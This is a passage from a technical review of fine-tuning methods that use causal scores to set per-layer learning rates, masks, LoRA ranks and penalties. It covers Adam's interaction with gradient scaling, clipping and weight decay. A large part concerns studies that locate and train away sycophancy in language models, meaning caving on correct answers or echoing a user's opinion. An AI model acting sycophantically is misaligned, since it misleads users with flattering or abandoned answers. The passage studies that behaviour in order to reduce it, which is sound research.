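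Layers and components also differ in size. In GPT-2, an MLP has twice as many weights as the attention block beside it, and it may score higher partly for that reason. Dividing each score by the component's number of weights gives the effect per weight, while the undivided score gives the effect of the whole component. Size also changes the average multiplier per weight. If layer 3 in the example had twice as many weights as each of the others, that average would be 1.28, and all four multipliers would have to be divided by 1.28 to bring it back to one.

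Learning rates can also have a minimum. For example, averaging each layer's score-based rate with the base rate gives every layer at least half the base rate. This lets training use backup heads that the scores missed, but it also lets training mask a behaviour in a low-scoring layer instead of removing it at its source.

The least visible choice concerns the total size of the step. Under Adam, most weights move by roughly their learning rate at each step, so with layers of equal size the length of the whole update, relative to uniform fine-tuning, is

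$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_l m_l^2}$$

When the multipliers average one, a uniform set gives a length of one, and any other set makes the total step longer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Length of the whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top-1 mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.64 | 1.31 |
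| Mixed half and half | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Proportional, same length as uniform | 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

At the same base rate, the proportional multipliers therefore produce a step 31% longer than uniform fine-tuning does, and this difference affects any comparison of the two. A mask that trains 8 of 28 layers at the base rate shortens the step to about 53% of its uniform length. Tuning the base rate separately for each method removes most of this problem.

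### Why scaling the gradient barely changes an Adam update

In plain gradient descent the update is $m_l\,\eta\,g_l$, and it makes no difference whether the code multiplies the learning rate or the gradient. With Adam it makes a great deal of difference. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$u_t = \beta_1 u_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

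They then update the weight by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat u_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The suggested settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

Now multiply every gradient in a layer by a positive constant $c$. The average $u$ is a weighted sum of gradients, so it grows by $c$. The average $v$ is a weighted sum of squares, so it grows by $c^2$, and its square root by $c$. The update becomes

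$$\eta\,\frac{c\,\hat u_t}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat v_t} + \epsilon} = \eta\,\frac{\hat u_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon/c}$$

Scaling the gradient by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c$, which usually changes the step very little because $\epsilon$ is so small. For a weight whose typical gradient is $10^{-5}$, a multiplier of 2.4 enlarges the step by 0.06%. Even a multiplier of 0.01 leaves about 91% of the step, so the weight is far from frozen. The multiplier has a noticeable effect only on weights whose gradients are around $10^{-8}$, where a multiplier of 2.4 enlarges the step by 41%.

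Kingma and Ba derive the exact cancellation for $\epsilon = 0$. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states a further condition, that the factor must stay constant over all steps. A developer who rescores the layers halfway through training and changes the multipliers therefore changes the size of the updates, but only temporarily. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady and its factor jumps from 1 to 2.4. The average of the gradient catches up within a few dozen steps, while the average of its square takes thousands. The update is about 2.1 times its old size after 20 steps and still about 1.2 times after 1,000 steps.

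Other optimisers behave differently. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), the size of an update follows the learning rate times the gradient in plain gradient descent, the learning rate alone in Adam, and the learning rate times the size of the weights in Adafactor, an alternative that uses less memory. To make a multiplier work under Adam, one applies it to the layer's learning rate or to the finished update:

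$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l - m_l\,\eta\,\frac{\hat u_l}{\sqrt{\hat v_l}+\epsilon}$$

A multiplier of zero is the exception. If a weight's gradient is zero from the first step, both of the optimiser's averages stay at zero and the update it computes is zero, so masking the gradient freezes the weight. But masking does not always freeze the weight if it starts after the first step, or if the optimiser also applies weight decay.

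### Clipping, momentum and weight decay

Most fine-tuning code limits the size of the gradient before the optimiser sees it. Global clipping measures the length of the gradient across all layers together and shrinks all of it if that length exceeds a threshold $C$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad \|g\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_l \|g_l\|^2}$$

Clipping depends on the total gradient length, so changing one layer's gradient can affect the others. Suppose the four layers of the example each have a gradient of length 0.5 and $C$ is 1. The total length is 1, so clipping does nothing. Multiplying the gradients by 0.16, 0.80, 2.40 and 0.64 raises the total to 1.31, so clipping cuts every layer's gradient by 24%, including those of layers that the developer had already slowed down. Adam would cancel out a constant cut, but clipping cuts some batches and not others.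 The gradient multipliers then mainly change how much each batch counts, which is unintended. Multiplying the learning rate avoids this because clipping happens before the learning rate is applied.

Masks also affect clipping. If only layer 3 trains and the code leaves the frozen layers out of the total gradient length, that length falls from 1 to 0.5 and clipping becomes rarer. If the code includes them, their gradients can still cause clipping to shrink layer 3's gradient.

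Adam's momentum is a running average of the gradient. When a mask sets a weight's gradient to zero partway through training, this average shrinks by only 10% per step, so the weight keeps moving. If its gradients had been steady, it travels the equivalent of roughly nine more full steps before it stops. Restoring the gradient after a long stretch of zeros is worse, because the average of the squared gradients is then close to zero and the first nonzero gradient can produce a step of about 3.2 times the learning rate, the upper bound that Kingma and Ba give for very sparse gradients.

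Applying the mask to the finished update avoids both problems, because the averages keep tracking the gradient while the weight stands still. Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, did this at random. At every step they skipped each block of weights with probability one half and doubled the updates of the rest. When they trained a 130-million-weight model from scratch, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out text) fell from 22.64 to 21.81, although the masks carried no information about what any block did. Their analysis shows that random skipping adds a term to the expected loss,

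$$\frac{1-p}{2p}\,\Delta_b^\top H_b\,\Delta_b$$

for each block $b$, where $p$ is the chance of keeping its update $\Delta_b$ and $H_b$ describes how sharply the loss curves. This penalises steps in directions where the loss bends upwards steeply. A mask that stays fixed throughout a short fine-tuning run is a different thing, since some weights never train at all. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare a causal mask with a random one before crediting the causal scores.

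Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, can move weights that a gradient mask was supposed to freeze. In AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, the pull is separate from the gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat u}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta\right)$$

As *CAST* (2025) notes, AdamW applies the same decay strength to all weights, regardless of their gradients. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay coefficient of $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight with zero gradient loses 2% of its value in 1,000 steps. Multiplying a layer's learning rate by 2.4 also makes its decay 2.4 times as strong.

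Older code adds weight decay to the gradient before Adam processes it, which can change weights that a mask is supposed to freeze. If the code masks the task's gradient first and adds the decay afterwards, the decay is the only gradient left, and Adam scales it up to nearly a full step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a masked weight of 0.02 would lose about half its value in 600 steps. Removing frozen weights from the optimiser reliably prevents this. LoRA users who put adapters only in the chosen layers avoid the problem because the original weights never enter the optimiser.

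### One learning rate, unequal change

Even with every multiplier at one, fine-tuning does not change all layers equally. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) measured the differences in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. He recorded activations at seven depths before and after training, rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the distance that remained. This Procrustes distance is 0 if the activations are the same apart from a rotation and about 1.41 if they have essentially nothing in common.

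In 189 of the 190 runs that did not equalise the layers' steps, activations changed more towards the output. Many of those runs used a lower learning rate in earlier layers, so the runs with a single rate are a fairer illustration. In these runs, further training on next-word prediction changed the activations of OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, by 0.007 a tenth of the way up and by 0.285 at the output. The figures were 0.101 and 0.813 for GPT-2 medium, and 0.123 and 0.285 for Pythia-160m, a small research model. Some build-up is expected even if every layer's weights move by the same amount, because each layer's activations also reflect changes in all earlier layers.

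To separate the causes, Billa rescaled each layer's finished update $\Delta_l$ so that every layer moved by the same fraction of the size of its own weights $W_l$:

$$\Delta_l \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{\|W_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}\,\Delta_l, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

The result depended on the model. He summarised each run by the slope of a line through the seven distances. Under this equal-step control, the slope rose from 0.208 to 0.296 in OPT-125m and from 0.174 to 0.265 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, but fell from 0.131 to zero in Pythia-160m. The control did remove most of the imbalance in OPT-125m if it is measured by the ratio of output change to early-layer change. The output had changed about 41 times as much as the early layers at one learning rate, but only about four times as much with equal steps (0.378 against 0.092).

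Billa argues that larger gradients near the output cause the part that equal steps remove. That cannot be the whole explanation, because he trained with AdamW, which cancels most differences in gradient size. AdamW does not cancel differences between layers in how consistently their gradients point the same way or in how large their weights are. Weight size matters because a step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one.

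A multiplier of 2.4 therefore means 2.4 times the learning rate, not 2.4 times the change in the weights. To control that change directly, a developer can replace $\tau$ with $m_l\tau$ in the equal-step rule. But the rule changes every layer by its set amount, even if the layer's gradient is mostly noise. Billa suspects this happened when he trained models to tell sentences apart. The early layers had almost no gradient, and the rule magnified what little there was. In OPT-125m, the slope went from 0.332 to −0.233.

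### Ranks, penalties and auxiliary losses

With LoRA, the scores can decide how large each adapter is instead of how fast it trains. Given a total rank $R$ to share out,

$$r_l = \max\!\left(r_{\min},\; \text{round}\!\left(R\,\frac{S_l}{\sum_j S_j}\right)\right)$$

With $R = 32$, which is rank 8 per layer under uniform fine-tuning, the four layers in the example get ranks 1, 6, 19 and 5. The one left over can go to layer 2, which lost the most from rounding. Rank limits the number of independent directions in which a layer's weights can change, but not how far they move. LoRA also multiplies the adapter by $\alpha/r$, so with $\alpha$ fixed at 16, layer 1's factor is 16 and layer 3's is 0.84. A developer who also wants layer 3 to change more may need to adjust $\alpha$ or the learning rate. Circuit-aware LoRA, which assigns different ranks to different layers, is one method of this kind.

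Billa's smaller experiments on adapter placement give reason for caution about putting all the trainable weights in a few layers. He put adapters either in the layers that had changed most in earlier fine-tuning or in randomly chosen ones, and raised their rank so that the total number of trainable weights matched that of small adapters in every layer. The small adapters in every layer usually reached the lowest loss. On BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words, the loss on its original task was 2.257 with adapters in every layer, 2.305 with random placement and 2.440 with placement in the layers that had changed most. He ranked layers by past change rather than by a causal score, so these results are not direct evidence against causal scoring.

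A penalty gives another way to slow a layer down. It adds to the loss a cost for moving away from the original weights $\theta_l^{(0)}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_l \lambda_l\,\big\|\theta_l - \theta_l^{(0)}\big\|^2, \qquad \lambda_l = \lambda_0\,\frac{P_l}{\bar P}$$

Here $P_l$ is the layer's causal score for an ability that the developer wants to keep, such as arithmetic, so the layers that matter most for arithmetic change least. The developer can instead use causal scores for the target behaviour and make the penalty weaker where those scores are high. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start of training and grows as a weight moves away from its starting value. The weight stops moving where this gradient and the task's gradient cancel. If the task's gradient stays the same, doubling $\lambda_l$ halves the distance the weight moves from its starting value.

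Scores can also weight an auxiliary loss, an extra training target attached to particular layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_l w_l\,\mathcal{A}_l$$

where $\mathcal{A}_l$ measures how far layer $l$ is from its target. Unlike a multiplier on the gradient, $w_l$ does not cancel under Adam. It changes the proportions in which the task and the extra target make up the gradient, and so changes its direction. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar limit in training on mixed data: Adam cancelled the overall size of the gradient, but the sources with the largest values still dominated it.

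### AG-REPA

The clearest published case of weights proportional to causal scores is *AG-REPA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which uses an auxiliary loss of this kind in a model that generates speech and other sounds. The model starts from noise and moves it step by step towards a recording. At each step, a 24-layer transformer predicts the velocity $v$, the direction to move in. The auxiliary loss speeds up training by making the activations of chosen layers resemble those of existing audio models, which serve as teachers. Earlier work usually chose the layer by its depth.

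AG-REPA scores each layer by skipping it and recording how much the predicted velocity changes:

$$S_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|v^{\setminus k} - v\|}{\|v\| + \epsilon}\right]$$

where $v^{\setminus k}$ is the prediction without layer $k$. This is zero ablation of a whole layer, and because the score is the length of a difference, it cannot be negative. The method keeps the three highest-scoring layers and gives each a weight equal to its share of their total score. For speech, layers 1, 2 and 7 score 0.192, 0.109 and 0.085, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. Scoring takes place during the first 5,000 steps and adds less than 0.5% to training time. The layers and weights then stay fixed until step 500,000.

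The measure of quality is Fréchet audio distance, which compares generated with real audio and is lower when they are more alike.

| Layers with the auxiliary loss | Speech | Other audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | 3.45 |
| Three random layers | 1.75 | 3.32 |
| Best single layer chosen by depth | 1.58 | 3.05 |
| Layers 1, 2 and 4, with the largest gradients | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| Three highest causal scores, equal weights | 1.32 | 2.59 |
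| Three highest causal scores, proportional weights | 1.29 | 2.56 |

The comparison with random layers is strong evidence that the choice of layers matters for this auxiliary loss. The evidence for weighting layers in proportion to their scores is much weaker. On speech, choosing the three layers accounts for 0.52 of the 0.55 improvement, and weighting them by score accounts for the remaining 0.03. Zhang, Xie and colleagues conclude that the weighting is "not a cosmetic choice", but they don't report how much these distances vary between runs, so the 0.03 difference could be chance.

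Scoring each model separately helped more than updating the scores during training. In the original model, always applying the loss to layers 1 to 3 worked almost as well as AG-REPA (a distance of 1.36 against 1.29, where lower is better). The gap was larger in F5-TTS, another speech generator, where this rule lowered the distance from 1.45 to 1.34 and fresh causal scores lowered it to 1.15. Rescoring repeatedly during training only improved the distance from 1.29 to 1.28 and took 19% longer.

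AG-REPA trains an audio model with an auxiliary loss for hundreds of thousands of steps, which is quite different from changing a language model's learning rates in a short fine-tuning run. An auxiliary loss at layer 7 also sends gradients back through layers 1 to 6, whereas a learning rate for layer 7 affects only that layer's weights.

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a language model with continuous learning rates set from causal scores. Some methods set a separate rate for each layer, but they base it on signals that training produces. The evidence on causal scores mostly concerns which layers or components to train at all. *Behemoth* (2026), for example, trained models on made-up facts and tested whether causal tracing identifies the best blocks to change. The blocks it identified were those where ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a single fact, worked best,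 but they were not the best blocks for fine-tuning. Training the final blocks changed the facts just as accurately and did less damage to other facts.

A direct test of continuous rates should compare them with uniform fine-tuning, a top-$k$ mask, and runs that assign the same multipliers to layers at random. Selection experiments do not need this last control. In the example, layer 1 might get 2.40 and layer 3 might get 0.16. If the layers are equal in size, shuffling keeps the average rate the same and the step length approximately the same, so a consistent advantage for the original order would be evidence that the causal scores help identify which layers to train faster.

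## The case for training the components that cause a behaviour

Most experiments that use causal scores in training fully train a few located components and freeze everything else. Supporters see this all-or-nothing approach as an advantage because a model's weights serve thousands of purposes, and training examples about one behaviour contain almost no information about how to preserve the others. If a few dozen attention heads produce the behaviour, a developer can train those heads and leave every other weight unchanged. Chen and colleagues compare this with continual learning methods, which keep the weights that matter for old tasks close to their original values while a model learns a new task.

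Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Constructive Circuit Amplification* that fine-tuning often strengthens a model's existing circuits (connected sets of components that carry out a task). They also cite evidence that sound and unsound mechanisms compete to determine the model's output. If this is right, uniform fine-tuning changes many weights unnecessarily, and a developer could get the same improvement by strengthening the sound mechanism or weakening the unsound one.

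Experiments can check this. Silencing the located components should weaken the behaviour, training them alone should change it about as much as training the whole model, and the model's other abilities should remain intact.

### Supervised pinpoint tuning

Chen and colleagues' supervised pinpoint tuning is the fullest test of the idea on sycophancy. They scored attention heads using pairs of conversations that differ by one word. In each conversation, the model answers a question, and the user replies either "I don't think that's right" or "I do think that's right", then asks whether the model is sure. They used path patching between the two conversations, with the model's output as the receiver, to measure each head's direct effect on the balance between "Apologies" and "Yes".

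Most of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B Chat had little effect. Patching the strongest two, 31.35 and 16.39, lowered the metric by 5.1% and 3.8%. To check the ranking, Chen and colleagues mean-ablated the top heads one after another. The share of correct answers the model apologised for fell from nearly all to 18%, and its accuracy after a challenge rose from 30% to at least 40%. The top 64 heads also gave the user's challenge an average attention score of 0.46, against 0.15 for the other heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that, just before the model replies, heads located by a different method also attend more to the user's words of doubt than other heads do.

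Chen and colleagues then trained only the top heads and froze the rest of the model, including every MLP. With 8 heads trained, Llama-2-13B kept 38% of its correct answers after being challenged. It kept 69% with 16 heads, 77% with 32 and 87% with 64. They chose 64 heads for this model and scaled the number for others. The table compares the result with full fine-tuning on the same data.

| Model | Heads trained | Correct answers kept, before (%) | Full fine-tuning | Heads only | GSM8K, before (%) | Full fine-tuning | Heads only |
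|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 21.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 | 18.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 192 | 23.7 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 63.6 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | 55.1 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 64 | 43.4 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
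| Qwen-72B | 192 | 42.8 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

In the Llama and Mistral models, training a few heads reduced sycophancy at least as much as full fine-tuning did, with far less damage to arithmetic. The KL divergence on ordinary web text was also 11 to 130 times smaller. Full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-13B's first answers, before any challenge, from 49% to 34%. The model held on to its correct answers when challenged, but it had fewer of them, so its accuracy after a challenge was 32%, hardly better than the original model's 30%. The model with 64 trained heads got 47% right at first and 48% after the challenge.

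Some side effects of full fine-tuning are probably changes in how the model formats its answers rather than losses of ability. Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, fell from 66% to 8%. A model that had lost the ability to reason would still get about half of them right by guessing, so the fine-tuned model had probably stopped giving its answers in the expected format.

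The Qwen models are a bigger problem for the case, because full fine-tuning did almost no harm to their arithmetic. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in how the developers trained these models may have made Qwen more robust. The learning rate may also explain the result. They fully fine-tuned the two smaller Qwen models with a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate they used for Llama and Mistral, and sycophancy still fell about as much as when they trained only the heads. A lower learning rate might have protected the Llama models' arithmetic too.

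Pinpoint tuning loses its advantage in side effects when compared with LoRA. With rank-16 adapters across the whole network, Llama-2-13B scored 37.9% on GSM8K, slightly above the 35.5% with pinpoint tuning, but it kept only 80% of its correct answers after a challenge, compared with 87%. Applying LoRA to just the 64 located heads gave 36.9% on GSM8K and kept 86% of correct answers. It also raised the share of correct answers for which the model did not apologise to 86%, from about 70% with either method alone. Randomly chosen heads also helped, but less.

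After pinpoint tuning, Chen and colleagues repeated the path patching and found that the strongest heads had lost much of their influence. The effect of head 16.39, for example, had fallen from 3.8% to 0.6%. This suggests that training changed the mechanism itself, as supporters would hope, but the result is not very surprising, because training could change only these heads.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether separately trained changes can be combined. They located 64 heads for mathematics and trained them in a separate run, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 33.9% to 43.5%. They then averaged the weight changes from this run and the sycophancy run, and added the average to the original model. The combined model scored 40.4% on GSM8K, keeping about two thirds of the gain, and kept 88% of its correct answers when challenged. The changes would probably have interfered more if the two behaviours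 relied heavily on the same weights.

The improvement did not carry over to a different kind of sycophancy. On survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, where a sycophantic model repeats the user's stated opinion, Llama-2-13B agreed with the user 83.5% of the time before training and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. Full fine-tuning did about the same (80.7%). The heads that respond to "Are you sure?" may have little to do with agreeing about politics, or the training data may have been too narrow for either method.

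### The method as a baseline

Mytsyk and colleagues rebuilt pinpoint tuning in 2026 as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model with a reward called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The reward favours answers that are more common among the model's own samples than those samples predicted, so unlike pinpoint tuning, it doesn't need correct answers to train on. They tested on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using true/false questions shown with and without a user's wrong opinion.

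To adapt the scoring to this task, the researchers replaced each attention head's output on 128 training questions with its value from the same question without the opinion, and measured the effect on the balance between the wrong and the right answer. They selected the 32 heads, out of 576, whose replacement most reduced the preference for the wrong answer. Silencing these heads brought the wrong answer's share of that balance to 0.43, while silencing 32 random heads left it at 0.59, so the selected heads matter more for this behaviour than random ones.

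They put rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query and output matrices and updated only the selected heads. To keep the other heads unchanged, they masked the gradients and reset the unselected heads' adapter entries to zero after every step.

Under the prompt used in training, the method reduced the share of questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 24% to 3%, and raised accuracy under pressure from 77% to 96%. But under a second prompt, which also asked the model to predict how often each answer would be given, accuracy fell from 73% to 61% with the user's opinion present and from 91% to 76% without it.

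Another baseline avoided this loss. Mytsyk and colleagues trained adapters on the attention matrices of every layer with the same 1,600 examples. The opinion then changed 1% of answers under the first prompt, and accuracy improved under the second prompt too, to 95% with the opinion and 97% without it. Each method had one training run and 100 test questions, so the difference between 1% and 3% is not meaningful. The difference between 95% and 61% is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but another training run might have given a smaller difference. The two runs also differed in learning rate and in whether they trained keys and values.

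This casts doubt on the claim that training the located heads corrects a behaviour at its source, since such a correction should survive a change in the instructions. One possible explanation is that Mytsyk and colleagues scored the heads on a single prompt format and found heads that matter mainly in that format. If so, scoring over several formats might help. But uniform adapters trained on the same narrow data did not have the problem. With only 32 heads available, training may have had to change those heads a lot, in ways that suited one format.

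### Neurons chosen by prediction

*A Few Bad Neurons* trains individual neurons rather than whole attention heads. It updates about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. It selects these neurons by how well they predict sycophancy, not by the effect of changing them.

The selection has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, processes the vector entering the MLP in each of about ten layers.
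2. A linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum, learns to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic conversations using these features.
3. The autoencoder's decoder translates the probe's weights back into weights on the numbers in the original vectors. These numbers are what the paper calls neurons.
4. The method keeps the neurons with the largest weights until they account for 20% of the total absolute weight, which takes 3.2% of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.

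Training updates only the neurons the probe selected and masks the gradients of all other weights. But a neuron that predicts a behaviour may not cause it. The probe learned from conversations that included the model's replies, so it could succeed by detecting flattering or deferential language that other components had produced. Adjusting neurons that only detect this language would not stop the other components from producing it.

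Training made both models less likely to choose the answer matching the user's opinion on language-research and philosophy questions, but more likely to do so on political questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 91% to 50% on language-research questions and from 90% to 50% on philosophy questions, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. In Gemma-2-9B, the rates went from 99% to 83%, 99% to 61%, and 74% to 86%, respectively. With two options, a rate of 50% could mean that the user's opinion no longer matters, but a model that picks between the options without reading them would also produce that rate. The increase on political questions makes the first explanation harder to accept. Pinpoint tuning with 48 heads, run as a baseline, left all three rates nearly unchanged in both models, much as Chen and colleagues had found in Llama-2-13B.

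The researchers also selected neurons with a probe trained directly on the activations, without the autoencoder. They report that its largest weights were very different from those of the first probe. Yet training the neurons it selected had similar effects. In the smaller model, the three rates went to 50%, 54% and 86%. If two different selections give nearly the same result, including the unwanted rise on political questions, the training data and the loss probably matter more than which neurons are trained.

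*A Few Bad Neurons* offers little support for the claim that training only the components that cause a behaviour has fewer side effects, because it reports no tests of general abilities and no run with randomly chosen neurons. The loss also penalised KL divergence from the original model, so a low divergence would not have shown that the choice of neurons was responsible. The researchers masked gradients but used AdamW with weight decay, so the supposedly frozen weights in the same matrices could still have shrunk a little.

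### One behaviour in several places

A much more extreme claim about location comes from Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In ten of eleven open models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, Noël traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix, and within it to the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts in order of strength:

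$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each part of a weight matrix takes the component of the incoming vector along one direction $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs it along another direction $u_i$. Noël's intervention shrinks or enlarges the strongest part of the chosen matrix without any training. A signal-to-noise ratio, calculated for every layer from the weights alone, indicates which matrix to change and how far it can safely be changed.

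In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël found that shrinking this part of the matrix lowered the rate at which models chose the sycophantic answer by 31 to 77 percentage points. Enlarging it raised sycophancy by 18 points on prompts that had not invited sycophancy. Testing both changes gives more causal evidence than *A Few Bad Neurons* has for its neurons. The tests show that this part of the matrix can control sycophancy, but not that this is its main function. The strongest direction of a matrix is likely to serve many purposes, and Noël found that shrinking it aggressively damaged other abilities. However, in one small model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, a moderate change both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

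The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where Noël found compliance spread across many directions and the intervention failed. But the earlier Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 is one of Chen and colleagues' clearest successes. With 32 of its heads trained, it kept 85% of its correct answers, up from 64%. If sycophancy is as spread out in that version, it can be spread across a model's MLP weights and still depend on a small set of attention heads.

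Studies of sycophancy have located it in about 4% of the attention heads, in 3% of the neurons entering the MLPs of about ten layers, and in one direction of one matrix. Several explanations fit all of these results.

The simplest explanation for the difference between Chen and colleagues' findings and Noël's is that each method can only find the kind of thing it searches for. Chen and colleagues ranked heads and excluded MLPs, partly because of the rule of thumb that MLPs store facts. When they trained the highest-scoring MLP along with the 64 heads, the model apologised less often, but its accuracy before a challenge fell from 47.0% to 43.6%. They took this as a reason not to train MLPs. But an entire MLP is a much larger target than one direction in one of its matrices, so the result does not contradict Noël's.

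The studies also use "sycophancy" to mean different behaviours. Retracting a correct answer, accepting a false statement and echoing a political opinion may depend on different components. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that sycophantic behaviours are causally separable inside models. The results on survey questions fit that view, since heads located with "Are you sure?" had almost no effect on echoing opinions in Llama-2-13B or the Gemma models.

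A sequence of components may produce sycophancy, and this explanation has the largest consequences for training. Some heads could carry the user's doubt to the end of the prompt, an MLP could turn it into a preference for agreeing, and later components could turn that preference into words. Interrupting any of these steps would stop the behaviour, so every study could be right about the components it identified.

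In that case there is no single source to train. Supporters' practical claim still holds if training some small set of components is enough to change the behaviour without disturbing much else. But the argument that training elsewhere merely hides the problem is weaker, since those other components may be another step in the same sequence. Choosing layer multipliers also becomes seriously difficult. Scores based on heads would speed up training in the layers that contain the strongest heads, while Noël's analysis would put almost all of the training into one layer, which may be a different one.

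### Circuits that change during training

Models are already sycophantic, but when a developer wants to teach a model a new ability, the circuit for it may not exist yet. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied this case using five kinds of mathematical problem that models got mostly wrong before fine-tuning, such as continuing a number sequence or finding a least common multiple. They note that earlier studies, which found that fine-tuning mostly adds a few components to existing circuits, used tasks the models could already do. GPT-2, for example, was already about 98% accurate at completing the sentences about Mary and John.

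They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights and used EAP-IG, the attribution method that averages gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts, to find a circuit at each checkpoint. Each circuit contained the 5% of connections with the highest scores. To measure how much the circuits changed from one checkpoint to the next, they calculated an average

$$\text{change rate} = 100\% \times \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n\,N}$$

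Here $N$ is the number of components in the original circuit, and $d_i$ is the number of components that joined or left it during the $i$-th interval between checkpoints. They did the same for connections.

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Connections appeared and disappeared mostly in the middle layers, new components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The circuits changed less and less as training went on. Part of the difference between connections and components may come from how change is measured, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does. Components would therefore look more stable even if the connections changed at random.

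Even so, the finding partly supports training located components. If the same heads and MLPs take part before and after training, a developer who locates them in the original model will have found most of the components behind the new ability, but will miss any that join the circuit during training.

Wang, Hu and colleagues used the changes to assign LoRA ranks, with a higher rank for layers whose connections changed more. The steps are:

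1. Find the circuit in the original model.
2. Fine-tune the model and find the circuit again.
3. Count the connections that changed in each layer.
4. Fine-tune the original model once more with larger adapters where more connections changed.

Across the five tasks, this circuit-aware LoRA improved performance by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA, which is a fairer baseline than full fine-tuning because it trains about as many weights as the circuit-aware version. The improvement is small, though, and the method needs an earlier training run just to produce the scores. The average also covers only the tasks that the models trained on, so it doesn't measure side effects.

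Circuit-aware LoRA gives a layer a high rank because training changed how it connects to other layers, whereas pinpoint tuning scores components by how much they cause the behaviour in the original model. A connection has no weights of its own, so training can change it only by altering what the earlier component writes to the residual stream or what the later one reads from it. These components may be in layers far apart. Counting changed connections is therefore a rather indirect guide to where the extra rank should go.

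Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that for two-step problems, such as a subtraction followed by a multiplication, the union of the circuits for the two operations approximated the circuit for the whole task. This could save developers from locating a new circuit for every combination of skills.

Another way to deal with a changing circuit is to find it repeatedly during training, as in circuit-tuning, which Li, Yuan and Wang proposed in 2025. The method finds the circuit for the task, masks out the connections outside it, updates the parameters that remain, and then repeats these steps on the updated model. It can therefore add components that become important partway through training and drop those that stop mattering.

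Searching for the causal components repeatedly during training would be very slow with real patching but is practical with gradient estimates. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes per pair of prompts, and an ordinary training step takes about three per example. Rescoring the components every 20 steps, using as many prompt pairs as there are examples in a batch, would therefore add only about 7% to the computation. However, a changing mask repeatedly freezes and unfreezes weights, which can cause problems with Adam's running averages that a fixed mask avoids.

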